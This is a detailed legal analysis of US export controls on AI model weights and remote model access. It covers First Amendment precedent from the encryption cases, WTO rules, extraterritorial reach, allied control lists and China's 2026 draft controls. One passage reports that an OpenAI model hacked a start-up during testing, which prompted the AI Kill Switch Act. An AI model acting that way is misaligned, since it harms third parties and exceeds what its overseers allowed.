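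Lutnick withdrew the restrictions a week after Legion sued, and no ruling or dismissal in the case has been reported. Anthropic, the obvious plaintiff, chose to negotiate instead of suing. The government can now argue that Legion's case is moot, meaning the court has nothing left to decide. A defendant usually can't end a case just by stopping the conduct that prompted it, if that conduct might start again. In *U.S. Ordnance v. State Department*, the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an arms maker's appeal because a letter from the department showed no reasonable expectation of a repeat. Lutnick's letter of 30 June supports Legion, because in it he expressly reserved the right to reimpose the requirement. Legion would still have to show that another order is likely enough, and likely to affect it.

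### How each kind of control would fare

A published rule on weights has the firmest legal basis. BIS could restore something like ECCN 4E091 under its general power to maintain a control list, without going through the section 4817 process for emerging technologies. The provisions on weights trained abroad would be the most open to challenge, because US jurisdiction over those weights may rest only on the origin of the chips used to train them.

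A letter on weights would probably also survive if it named particular recipients or countries and a risk connected with them. The repeal of ECCN 4E091 does not change this, because unpublished weights remain subject to the EAR even when no entry lists them. A worldwide letter would be less likely to survive. Rozenshtein warns that it could also do considerable harm inside the developer by keeping foreign researchers away from the models they are supposed to make safe.

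A letter on remote use is probably unlawful when it covers ordinary customers everywhere, because it treats remote use as an export, and neither ECRA's definition nor BIS's own advice does. The letter can still be effective. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and a company in its position may never find it worthwhile to go to court.

The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would settle most of that question in the government's favour, though BIS would still have to show that what it was controlling was an item. The Senate version might settle it only for users of concern. The Center for American Progress mentions two bills that take a different approach: the Frontier Act, which would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, and the AI Kill Switch Act. Ted Lieu, one of the four House members who had questioned Lutnick, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced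 the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI model hacked a start-up during testing, as DW reported in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). If the government could stop a model directly, it would not need to call a customer's question an export, and it could apply the same order to users in the United States and abroad.

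## Would the First Amendment block a control on weights?

Congress exempted export controls from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, but a developer could still challenge a control on weights under the First Amendment by arguing that a model's weights or its answers are speech. No court has decided whether either is speech. The closest precedent dates from the 1990s, when three Americans sued over export controls on encryption software.

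The strength of a speech claim depends on the test a court applies. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, so the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They usually apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws and to laws on conduct that is partly expressive. Under that test, the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. Courts are most hostile to a prior restraint, which is an order or licensing requirement that stops speech before it takes place.

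### Encryption as a munition

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide from American intelligence, so the State Department classed it as a munition and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The department told him he needed a licence for the program, instructions in English, and an academic paper describing the method. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

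In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose rules treated encryption more strictly than other software. Posting a program on a website counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners out. The usual exemptions for publicly available software and fundamental research did not apply. Officials judged whether each proposed export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could not ask a court to review the decision.

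The rules also treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier, and the department replied that the book was in the public domain and needed no licence. Karn then asked about a disk of encryption source code, and the State Department (1995) confirmed on appeal that the disk was a "defense article".

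### Three lawsuits

Karn sued and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey assumed that the code was speech but upheld the control as content-neutral. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after Commerce had taken over encryption licensing.

Bernstein did better, winning before Judge Marilyn Hall Patel in 1997. She held that the Commerce rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they singled out encryption from other software. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld the result by two votes to one, on narrower grounds. The majority reasoned that people write source code to be read by other people, and that cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations. One expert witness illustrated this with an ancient method for finding a square root: guess, average the guess with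 the number divided by the guess, and repeat. A trained reader can follow the same method in a few lines of code.

The government replied that it was controlling what encryption code did, regardless of the ideas it expressed. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument, reasoning that computers would soon obey spoken commands and that a little functionality could not remove speech's protection. It then found that the scheme gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked both firm deadlines and judicial review. The court expressed no view on object code. In dissent, Judge T.G. Nelson argued that people mostly export encryption code to supply a working tool, and that Bernstein should have challenged the rules only as they applied to him.

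Less than five months later, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) after a majority of its active judges voted to rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules on open-source encryption software, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but Patel ruled in 2003 that he lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue.

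Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider the code's function when they weigh the government's reasons for a restriction. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would directly and materially reduce them. The court did not apply this test to the encryption controls, which had just changed, and sent the case back to the lower court.

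*Junger* is the only one of these rulings that still binds other courts, and it binds only the federal courts of Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. *Bernstein*, which some lawyers cite for the slogan "code is speech", has no legal force. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, took a similar view to *Junger* in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a copyright case about a program for unlocking DVDs. It held that the First Amendment applied to the code but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban was content-neutral. The two rulings with legal force, *Junger* and *Corley*, treat source code as speech but still let the government restrict it for what it does, and neither concerned weights.

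### Are weights speech?

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that code deserves protection only when people use it to communicate with one another, much as they use language. A programmer can read a short Python program and see what its author meant, but even an expert who looks at billions of weights learns almost nothing without running the model or analysing it by computer. He concludes that a control on weights regulates function, because their main use is to make a machine do something.

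Rozenshtein argues that even if a model's weights are the most precise way to convey how it works, that does not make them speech. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but if that made the padlock speech, every object would be speech. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that a training process produces the weights and no human writes them. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise treat sharing weights as conduct.

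This argument is weakest where it infers that weights are not speech because people cannot read them. Nobody can read the grooves of a record or the bytes of a photograph either, and Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because players cannot read its object code. His test of whether expression outweighs function also has a problem in the Sixth Circuit, which reversed a judge who had decided Junger's case in much the same way. His narrower point, that people do not use weights to exchange ideas, would be stronger there. But researchers share weights so that others can study them, and a court would want to know how common that is.

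The government would also have to reconcile this argument with its position on export law. Under ECRA it classes weights as technology, a form of information, but in a speech case it would call the same file machine instructions. A court could accept both descriptions, since some information is useful only to a machine, but a developer's lawyers would cite one to dispute the other.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, treats weights as data that a program operates on. A language model's weights encode statistical patterns from a large body of human writing. Developers choose that writing with care, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech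 can itself be protected expression. Paradis concludes that language models are "pure speech" and that laws aimed at them should face strict scrutiny. He does not extend this claim to other kinds of models, such as a model of how proteins fold.

Paradis's answer to the point about unreadability is strong, but his argument for strict scrutiny is weaker. Even if weights are speech, a law that restricts them for reasons unrelated to their message may be content-neutral. The 2025 rule's compute threshold, for example, would have covered both the Fox News model and the MSNBC model. The Justices may also be less receptive than Paradis hopes. According to Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, almost every Justice in *NetChoice* expressed doubt that using AI tools counts as protected speech, at least on social media.

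A rule based on dangerous capabilities would give Paradis a better case. The June 2026 letters were about a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, which a user sees as text. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a later version of his paper with Aaron Scher, Mark (2025) writes that courts might well treat safety tests of a model's text as content-based. He adds that a rule could still survive strict scrutiny, and Paradis agrees that national-security laws sometimes have. A developer challenging a compute threshold could probably expect intermediate scrutiny at most.

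### Do Americans have a right to a model's answers?

A user's question to a model is plainly human speech, but it is disputed whether the answer is anyone's speech. Salib argues in *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) that it is nobody's, because a chatbot can produce almost any opinion, including ones that neither its developer nor its user holds, and so does not communicate the thoughts of either. He still expects the First Amendment to give some weaker protection, because restricting a tool for speaking or listening also burdens the people who use it.

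Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on the rights of listeners instead. The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold argues that if the source of an idea does not matter, Americans have a right to hear it from a machine. But the propaganda in *Lamont* had human authors. Mark objects that hearing a tree fall does not make the crash speech, although he expects courts to protect text that someone produces using a model as a tool.

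Barthold's second argument is that developers exercise editorial judgment when they choose training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. This could matter for an order like the one in June, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards. Barthold's theory would treat those safeguards as expressive choices, but a court might equally regard a filter that blocks hacking requests as a safety device, especially when the company describes it that way.

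American users seem likely to have some First Amendment right, since even Salib and Rozenshtein leave room for one. It would probably not be a right to any particular model, and it would not help users get the weights. Rozenshtein points out that most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. The 2025 rule did not restrict that access, but in June 2026 Americans lost access to both models. The government could reply that its letter covered only foreign persons and foreign destinations, and that Anthropic chose to cut off everyone. That reply is weak because Anthropic had no practical way to separate its foreign users from the rest before the deadline.

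### Safeguards for a licensing system

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes a way to live with the uncertainty. He considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. The government would then lose little if a court later sided with the developers. Mark lists four safeguards that a licensing system for speech needs:

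- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- prompt decisions
- access to judicial review
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

Most of this list comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The Supreme Court later held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a content-neutral permit system does not need all of *Freedman*'s procedures, but still needs standards definite enough to guide officials and let courts review their decisions. *Thomas* undercuts the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, whose judges had treated content-neutral and content-based licensing alike.

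The 2025 rule would have met some of the requirements on the list. An exporter could count training operations and check whether a recipient's headquarters was in an approved country, so officials had much less discretion than under the encryption rules. But the presumption of denial put the burden on the applicant, and ECRA ruled out ordinary judicial review of a refusal. BIS could have changed the presumption on its own, but adding the usual form of judicial review would take an Act of Congress.

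Under Vagle's approach, the government would sometimes have to defend a refusal with classified evidence, before a judge who might take months. That burden would still be worth accepting in a permanent system, since losing a challenge to the whole scheme could remove the control at once. This nearly happened with encryption, when the Ninth Circuit panel refused to rewrite the rules line by line and so upheld a ruling that covered hardware and technology as well as source code.

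### Sending weights to a foreign company

BIS could most easily defend refusing an American developer a licence to send closed weights to a Polish software company. The developer keeps the file secret from everyone else and is selling a working product, so it would struggle to present the sale as a contribution to public debate. Bernstein, by contrast, wrote Snuffle partly to make a political point about the export rules, and left out a component it needed to run. Judge Nelson's view that exporters mostly supply tools would describe this developer well, though it described Bernstein poorly.

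The Polish company would have no First Amendment claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The American developer could still object, since the *Bernstein* judges thought that cutting a speaker off from a foreign audience burdens the speaker. But courts have been unsympathetic to such claims. In a 2008 case that Mark cites, an engineer charged with illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor argued that code is speech, but the judge let the indictment stand.

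In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. A Polish software company is not a terrorist group, so the government would need evidence that the weights might spread beyond it. The developer would also have a stronger case if it wanted to show the weights to a visiting academic who studies how models work. That would be a deemed export, but it would be much closer to the scientific exchange that the judges in the encryption cases protected.

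### Publishing weights

A ban on publication would be far riskier for the government. Publishing a model gives researchers and critics material to examine, and some people might publish one to protest AI regulation. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply to such a protest, though he thinks the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

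The exemption for published weights therefore made the 2025 rule easier to defend under the First Amendment. Commerce had denied encryption software the exemption it gave other published software, and Patel struck the rules down for that difference in treatment. BIS treated weights like other published technology. It could argue in court that the rule stopped nobody from addressing the public, and that a developer who wanted to contribute to science could post the file. In *Bernstein*, Nelson had cited the freedom to print source code in books as evidence that the government was not targeting ideas.

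The exemption also had a drawback, because a developer could release a dangerous model to the entire world but could not send it privately to one company in Poland. A court applying strict scrutiny might ask how that protected national security. The government's best answer would be that developers rarely give away models that are very expensive to train, so the rule covered the transfers most likely to happen.

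If the government did ban publication, it could try to show that release would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country, the standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. It has met that standard once, in 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. To meet the standard for weights, the government would need evidence about a particular model, and that evidence would stop being persuasive as soon as someone else released an equally capable model.

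Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein think a less drastic law could survive. They defended a 2024 California bill that would have restricted the release of a model unless its developer could reasonably rule out certain catastrophic uses, such as help with biological weapons. They think courts should apply intermediate scrutiny and uphold it. They expect courts would rule differently if officials rejected developers' safety certifications without reading them, or set standards that nobody could meet.

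### Keeping foreigners from using a model

A ban on foreign use stops people from asking questions and receiving answers, which raises a First Amendment problem that a control on weights alone avoids. A French engineer living in San Francisco could invoke the First Amendment against such a ban, though a customer in Warsaw could not. Even lawyers who think weights are not speech might not defend the ban. Rozenshtein and his co-authors, for example, accept that users and listeners may have rights.

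The government would also have trouble meeting intermediate scrutiny on these facts. The Sixth Circuit's test requires that a restriction directly and materially reduce a real harm. If weaker models could find the same software flaws, as Anthropic reported, taking Fable 5 away from every foreigner would have done little to protect anyone. The government would need evidence of something that Anthropic's tests had missed.

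No court has tested the letter of 12 June as a prior restraint. The government would first argue that ECRA is a general law that covers machine tools as well as chatbots. Courts rarely treat general laws, such as building codes, as prior restraints. But this letter named two products from one company that was already fighting the administration in court. Judges distrust unlimited licensing power because officials can use it against their critics.

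If a court applied the four safeguards, the letter would probably fail all of them. The government published no criteria for granting licences and set no special deadline for a decision. ECRA barred ordinary judicial review, and the company had to justify each export. Secrecy alone would not decide the case, because an order can bind its recipient without being made public. But the law requires a standard that exists before the order, so that a judge can check the order against it.

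The unpublished framework of August 2026 has a similar weakness, but it is formally voluntary, so a developer challenging it would first have to prove that the government had forced it to take part.

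## What does international law allow, and what are China and US allies doing?

If a Polish software company cannot get an American model's weights, its government may have a claim under trade law, though the company has none under the First Amendment. The World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees treaties in which its 166 members, including the United States and China, promise not to restrict trade with one another except on grounds listed in the treaties. Only governments can bring a complaint, and the European Union, which runs trade policy for its members, would bring Poland's.

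### Are weights a good, a service or neither?

The strictest rules on exports cover goods. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids members from restricting exports except through duties, taxes or other charges, and it lists export licences among the forbidden means. In 1988, a GATT panel applied the article to Japan, treating delays of up to three months in licensing semiconductor exports as a restriction. A worldwide licence requirement with a presumption of denial, like the one BIS wrote for weights in 2025, would be a much clearer breach.

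Under Article I, any advantage that a member gives to goods bound for one country must also go to the same goods bound for every other member. BIS let companies from 18 foreign destinations receive weights without a licence and gave Polish companies nothing comparable. The United States could reply that the exception depended on where a company had its headquarters and not on where the weights were going, since an American cloud company could have taken them to Poland. That defence would probably fail, because in *Canada – Autos* (2000) the WTO's appeals judges looked at the practical effect of a tariff exemption that formally depended on which company was importing, and found that it favoured some countries over others.

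All this applies only if weights are a "product". Weights shipped abroad on a drive probably are, because customs officers treat recorded media as goods, but the status of the same file sent over a network is unsettled. WTO members agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but never agreed on how to classify them.

The file is arguably a good, because the buyer gets the same thing whether it arrives over the internet or by courier, and it would be odd if the delivery method determined whether Article XI applied. The argument that it is a service has some support in *China – Publications and Audiovisual Products* (2009), where the United States persuaded the WTO's judges that China's promises under the services treaty on distributing sound recordings covered music sent over the internet. However, that ruling interpreted China's own promises and did not decide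 that every download is a service. A developer that hands over weights may also be supplying neither a good nor a service, and simply licensing a trade secret. The WTO's treaty on intellectual property requires members to protect trade secrets but does not require them to let owners license them abroad. BIS classifies weights as technology, not as a commodity, which would help the United States argue that Article XI does not apply.

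The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) would restrain Washington less, because it has no equivalent of Article XI. A member's promises on market access open its own market to foreign suppliers, and the duty of equal treatment protects foreign services and their suppliers, not foreign customers. When the June 2026 order cut off a customer in Warsaw, the supplier was American, so Poland would have had little basis for a complaint. A Polish cloud company that wanted to host an American model in 2025 would have had a better case. It would have been offering a service to the American developer, and BIS let the developer buy that service from a German competitor without a licence.

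### Who decides what security requires?

If a control on weights breached these rules, the United States would invoke the security exceptions. GATT Article XXI lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or other goods supplied to a military establishment, or is taken during a war "or other emergency in international relations". GATS Article XIV bis is nearly identical.

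The United States argues that the words "which it considers" make the exception self-judging, so once a government invokes Article XXI, a panel can only note that it has done so. The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) disagreed. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could judge whether one of the three situations existed, and that an emergency meant armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or general instability, not merely a political or economic dispute. It also held that a government may largely define its own security interests, but must do so in good faith, and that its measure must be a plausible way of protecting them. The panel found that Russia had met these tests and ruled in its favor.

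Later WTO panels have found that governments failed these tests. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but saw no plausible connection between it and Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating Qatari sports coverage. In December 2022 the United States lost several cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs because the panels did not consider a worldwide glut of steel an emergency. It lost another case that month over a rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China". The panel accepted that the United States had real concerns about Hong Kong, but found that relations had not deteriorated enough to count as an emergency.

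Under this case law, the US government could easily defend refusing weights to the Chinese armed forces, at least if weights are goods. To defend refusing them to every Chinese company, it would have to show an emergency, and the Hong Kong ruling would count against it. To defend refusing them to Poland, it could argue that its emergency is with Russia or China and that weights sent to third countries might end up there. That argument is plausible, but it does not explain why a secure data centre owned by a Polish company is more dangerous than one owned by a German company.

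The United States has little to fear from losing a WTO case. It has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which keeps the ruling from becoming binding. The United States did so after its defeats in 2022. Three days after the steel rulings, China requested consultations on American chip controls. The United States answered that the WTO could not review matters of national security, and the WTO has not ruled on those controls.

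A country that blocks a ruling in this way still faces some constraint. The panel's reasoning is public, other governments can cite it, and a 2021 law lets the EU retaliate. But the process is slow. A complainant normally has to spend 60 days in consultations before it can ask for a panel, and Lutnick's controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. China is more exposed than the United States because it has agreed with the EU, Japan and others to send appeals between them to arbitrators. If the EU won a case against a Chinese control on weights, China could not block the ruling by appealing to a body that cannot meet.

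### Claiming authority over weights trained abroad

In 2025 BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. International law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do elsewhere. Neither basis gives the United States authority over a Singaporean company that trains a model in Malaysia.

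The United States could rely on several other arguments. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad unless a rule forbids it. Many states also accept jurisdiction over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home or threatens their security. The United States has applied its export controls to reexports for decades, and most foreign companies comply. Buyers of controlled chips often accept conditions on how they use them, so they cannot easily claim surprise. That argument would not work against a company that bought its chips before BIS wrote the rule.

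European governments made the opposing case in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology to build equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that a state has no authority over people in another country just because they hold goods or technology that came from it. A Dutch court then ordered an American-owned company in The Hague to deliver equipment for the pipeline despite the American ban. Reagan lifted the controls within months.

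That objection applies more strongly to weights than it did to pipeline equipment. A chip made in Taiwan may have been designed with American software, but weights trained on that chip contain no part of it. The effects argument is also difficult to apply to a rule that covered every model above the threshold, regardless of its capabilities or destination. On balance, the claim is hard to defend for a model with no other American connection, though no international court has ruled on a similar claim.

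China made a similar objection in January 2025, when its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) accused the United States of expanding "long-arm jurisdiction" and obstructing other countries' normal trade with China, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules*. But China already had comparable powers under export regulations that took effect in December 2024. The newsletter Geopolitechs describes one clause, which says MOFCOM "may" require a licence, as a softer Chinese version of the American rules on foreign-made products. In October 2025 MOFCOM went further and claimed control over some items made abroad with Chinese technology or materials, including rare earths, as Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) explains. It then suspended the measures in a trade truce that left the legal framework intact, according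 to Pillsbury. The Japanese trade agency JETRO (2026) said the suspension would end on 10 November 2026.

China still objects when others apply their laws extraterritorially, though it does so itself. Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026) reported that in August 2026 China's justice ministry declared that the EU had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction in an investigation of the Chinese retailer JD.com. States make customary international law partly through their own conduct, so China's practice weakens its complaint about the United States more than it weakens the European objection.

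Foreign companies may have to obey American export controls whether or not international law allows them, because a company that needs American chips, software or customers cannot risk challenging them in court. Geopolitechs notes that American rules of this kind effectively kept ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan from selling advanced chipmaking equipment to Chinese customers.

### Do allied control lists cover weights?

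A government can avoid the problem of extraterritorial reach if its allies adopt the same control under their own laws. The usual forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states, including the United States, Japan, most EU members and Russia, coordinate controls on arms and on civilian technology with military uses. China is not a member. Participants agree on common control lists by consensus, but each decides under its own law which exports to license. The arrangement is not a treaty and cannot require a member to refuse an export.

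The Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists include powerful computers and, since 2013, certain tools for creating and controlling "intrusion software", which breaks into other people's machines. The lists have no entry for model weights. Adding one would require Russia's consent, which has been hard to get since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. As in American law, the members would also have to name the product that weights serve or, as BIS did, list weights outright.

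The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 is binding law, and its control list mostly follows Wassenaar's. In September 2025 the European Commission added items that Russia's opposition had kept off the Wassenaar list, such as quantum computers, but it added no entry for AI model weights. A French developer can therefore usually send closed weights to a customer in Brazil without seeking authorization.

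The regulation lets governments require a licence for an unlisted item if it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or have a military use in a country under an arms embargo. A member state can also create its own control on grounds of public security, and other members can then apply it to exports from their territory. Exports include electronic transfers and making software or technology available online to people outside the EU. A control on weights could work within this system, but the EU has not created one.

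### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2026), and its science ministry published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in medicine and solar power. MOFCOM had consulted companies beforehand, and in July Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reported that regulators were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

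China's export catalogue lists prohibited and restricted technologies. Nobody may export a prohibited technology under any circumstances, while exports of a restricted one go through a review governed by other laws, according to CSET's introduction to its translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, sets out the tests for large models. The core technology of a model becomes restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

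- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world

Training data can also bring a model under the controls. China's data law labels data "core" or "important" if leaking it could harm national security or the public interest. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of models trained on core data and restrict exports of those trained on important data, whatever their size. MOFCOM (2026) told reporters that separate entries on hacking would prohibit exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A Chinese counterpart to Mythos might come under those entries even if it met none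 of the three general tests.

The parameter test would be easier to check than the American count of training operations, because an inspector who found the weights file could roughly estimate the parameter count from the file's size. But a developer can stay under the limit by building a smaller model, and Rong's own examples show that size is a poor measure of ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, well under the limit, yet ranks in the world's top ten.

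The ranking test would catch such a model. It would also close the gap that the 2025 rule left for developers with unusually efficient secret methods, but it would make developers less certain whether their models are covered. A developer can calculate a model's operations and parameters before training starts, but it cannot know the model's rank until the model and its rivals are finished, and the rank may depend on who compiles the ranking. The rank can also change after release even if the weights stay the same.

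According to MOFCOM, Chinese companies may still offer even restricted models to foreigners through APIs, apps, websites and online software, and may put lightweight versions on users' own devices abroad. MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the same distinction between using a service and transferring the underlying technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) confirms that installing a restricted model on servers abroad is controlled. However, a Chinese company that installs the model on its own cloud abroad can expect an automatic licence, which MOFCOM says it will issue more or less on application.

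The draft would not cover technology already in the public domain. Rong notes that this exempts the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which both exceed two trillion parameters, but not ERNIE 5.0, a closed model that is just as large. MOFCOM lists open-sourcing among the exports that would receive automatic licences, so a developer would apparently have to apply for a licence before publishing a restricted model. By contrast, an American developer could publish weights under the 2025 rule without notifying BIS.

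| | ECCN 4E091 (2025) | China's draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | 10^26 training operations, rising as open-weight models improve | 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters or a top-ten rank |
| **Training data** | Sensitivity of the data irrelevant | Core data leads to a ban, important data to a restriction |
| **Remote use** | Free | Free |
| **Publishing weights** | No permission needed | Automatic licence for restricted models |
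| **Running a model on the developer's own servers abroad** | No licence in most countries for companies from approved countries, if the site was secure | Automatic licence |
| **Giving weights to a foreign company** | No licence for most recipients from approved countries; presumption of denial for others | Licence after review |
| **Weights trained abroad** | Covered if the chips were under US jurisdiction | Control depends on a transfer out of China |
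| **Legal status** | Never enforced; repealed in November 2026 | Proposed; temporary registration duty in force |

The row on foreign training applies to Chinese companies that rent chips in countries such as Malaysia. Weights they produce there are not transferred out of China, so they may not need a licence under MOFCOM's test, unless the company sent restricted know-how abroad to train them.

The published draft does not sort recipients by country the way BIS did, but MOFCOM promised easier terms for exports that support cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025. If weights are goods, those terms would raise the same problem of unequal treatment as the American list of approved countries. MOFCOM describes the scheme as ordinary international practice that targets no country.

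One part has applied since 16 October. Exporters must register with MOFCOM before they export any of the 40 technologies, and this includes exports that were already under way on that date. The duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, changes that put the technology's owner or controller in foreign hands, and any other case that MOFCOM specifies by notice. Exporters must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. According to the ministry's answers, published by the news site Phoenix (2026), they must also decide for themselves whether their technology is covered.

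BIS's rule on weights had no counterpart to the provision on foreign owners. A buyer who acquires a developer gets its weights and engineers without anyone having to send a file abroad. Rong connects the provision with Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August.

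DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within a week of the announcement, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. That suggests MOFCOM is not using registration to hold back China's leading open-weight developers, though two quick clearances are weak evidence of how it would treat a closed model. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. By early December, no final version had been reported, so the registration duty continued and the proposed licensing system had not begun.

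### After the cut-off of June 2026

Allied governments have said little publicly about the June order. Semafor reported frustration among European officials, but no known legal challenge followed. The EU's law against economic coercion would have been a poor fit, because it applies when a foreign government uses trade to pressure the EU or a member state into changing its policy, and Lutnick asked nothing of Europe in his letter.

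*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes three quick reactions. The day after Anthropic switched off its models, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls".

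Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that none of this was a coincidence. Sakana's advertising, at least, was plainly a response, but large models take time to train, so Z.ai and Rio must have had theirs nearly ready. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention that Singapore's national model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, build on Qwen, but both projects chose Qwen in 2025, before the cut-off. These examples show that governments and companies had alternatives and that sellers saw an opening, but not that any ally changed its policy because of the June order.

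The order gave allies a concrete reason to prefer weights they can hold themselves. No foreign government can switch off a copy of Qwen that runs on a server in Singapore. Singapore would still depend on Alibaba for the next version, and under the October draft Alibaba might need a licence from Beijing to publish it.

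## Could anyone detect and stop an unlawful transfer of weights?

A closed-weight model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up two terabytes. Developers keep the real numbers secret, but Anthropic referred to "multi-terabyte" weights in its risk report of February 2026, so the example is about the right size. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection could send the file abroad in about 27 minutes.

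Shipping chips requires a freight company and a customs declaration, and customs officers can inspect the shipment, but model weights can be sent over a network without any of these steps. If the sender encrypts the file, anyone monitoring the connection sees only unreadable data, which data centres routinely send. BIS would normally learn of an unlawful transfer only from the sender's records, an employee who reported it, or signs that someone abroad was running the model.

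A control on weights therefore depends on the developer, which has its own reasons to guard them. Heim told ChinaTalk that training a model above the 2025 threshold would cost more than $100 million in computing and probably take a billion dollars' worth of hardware. A rival with a copy of the weights could sell the same service without that expense, so few developers would want to hand over their best model even if the law allowed it.

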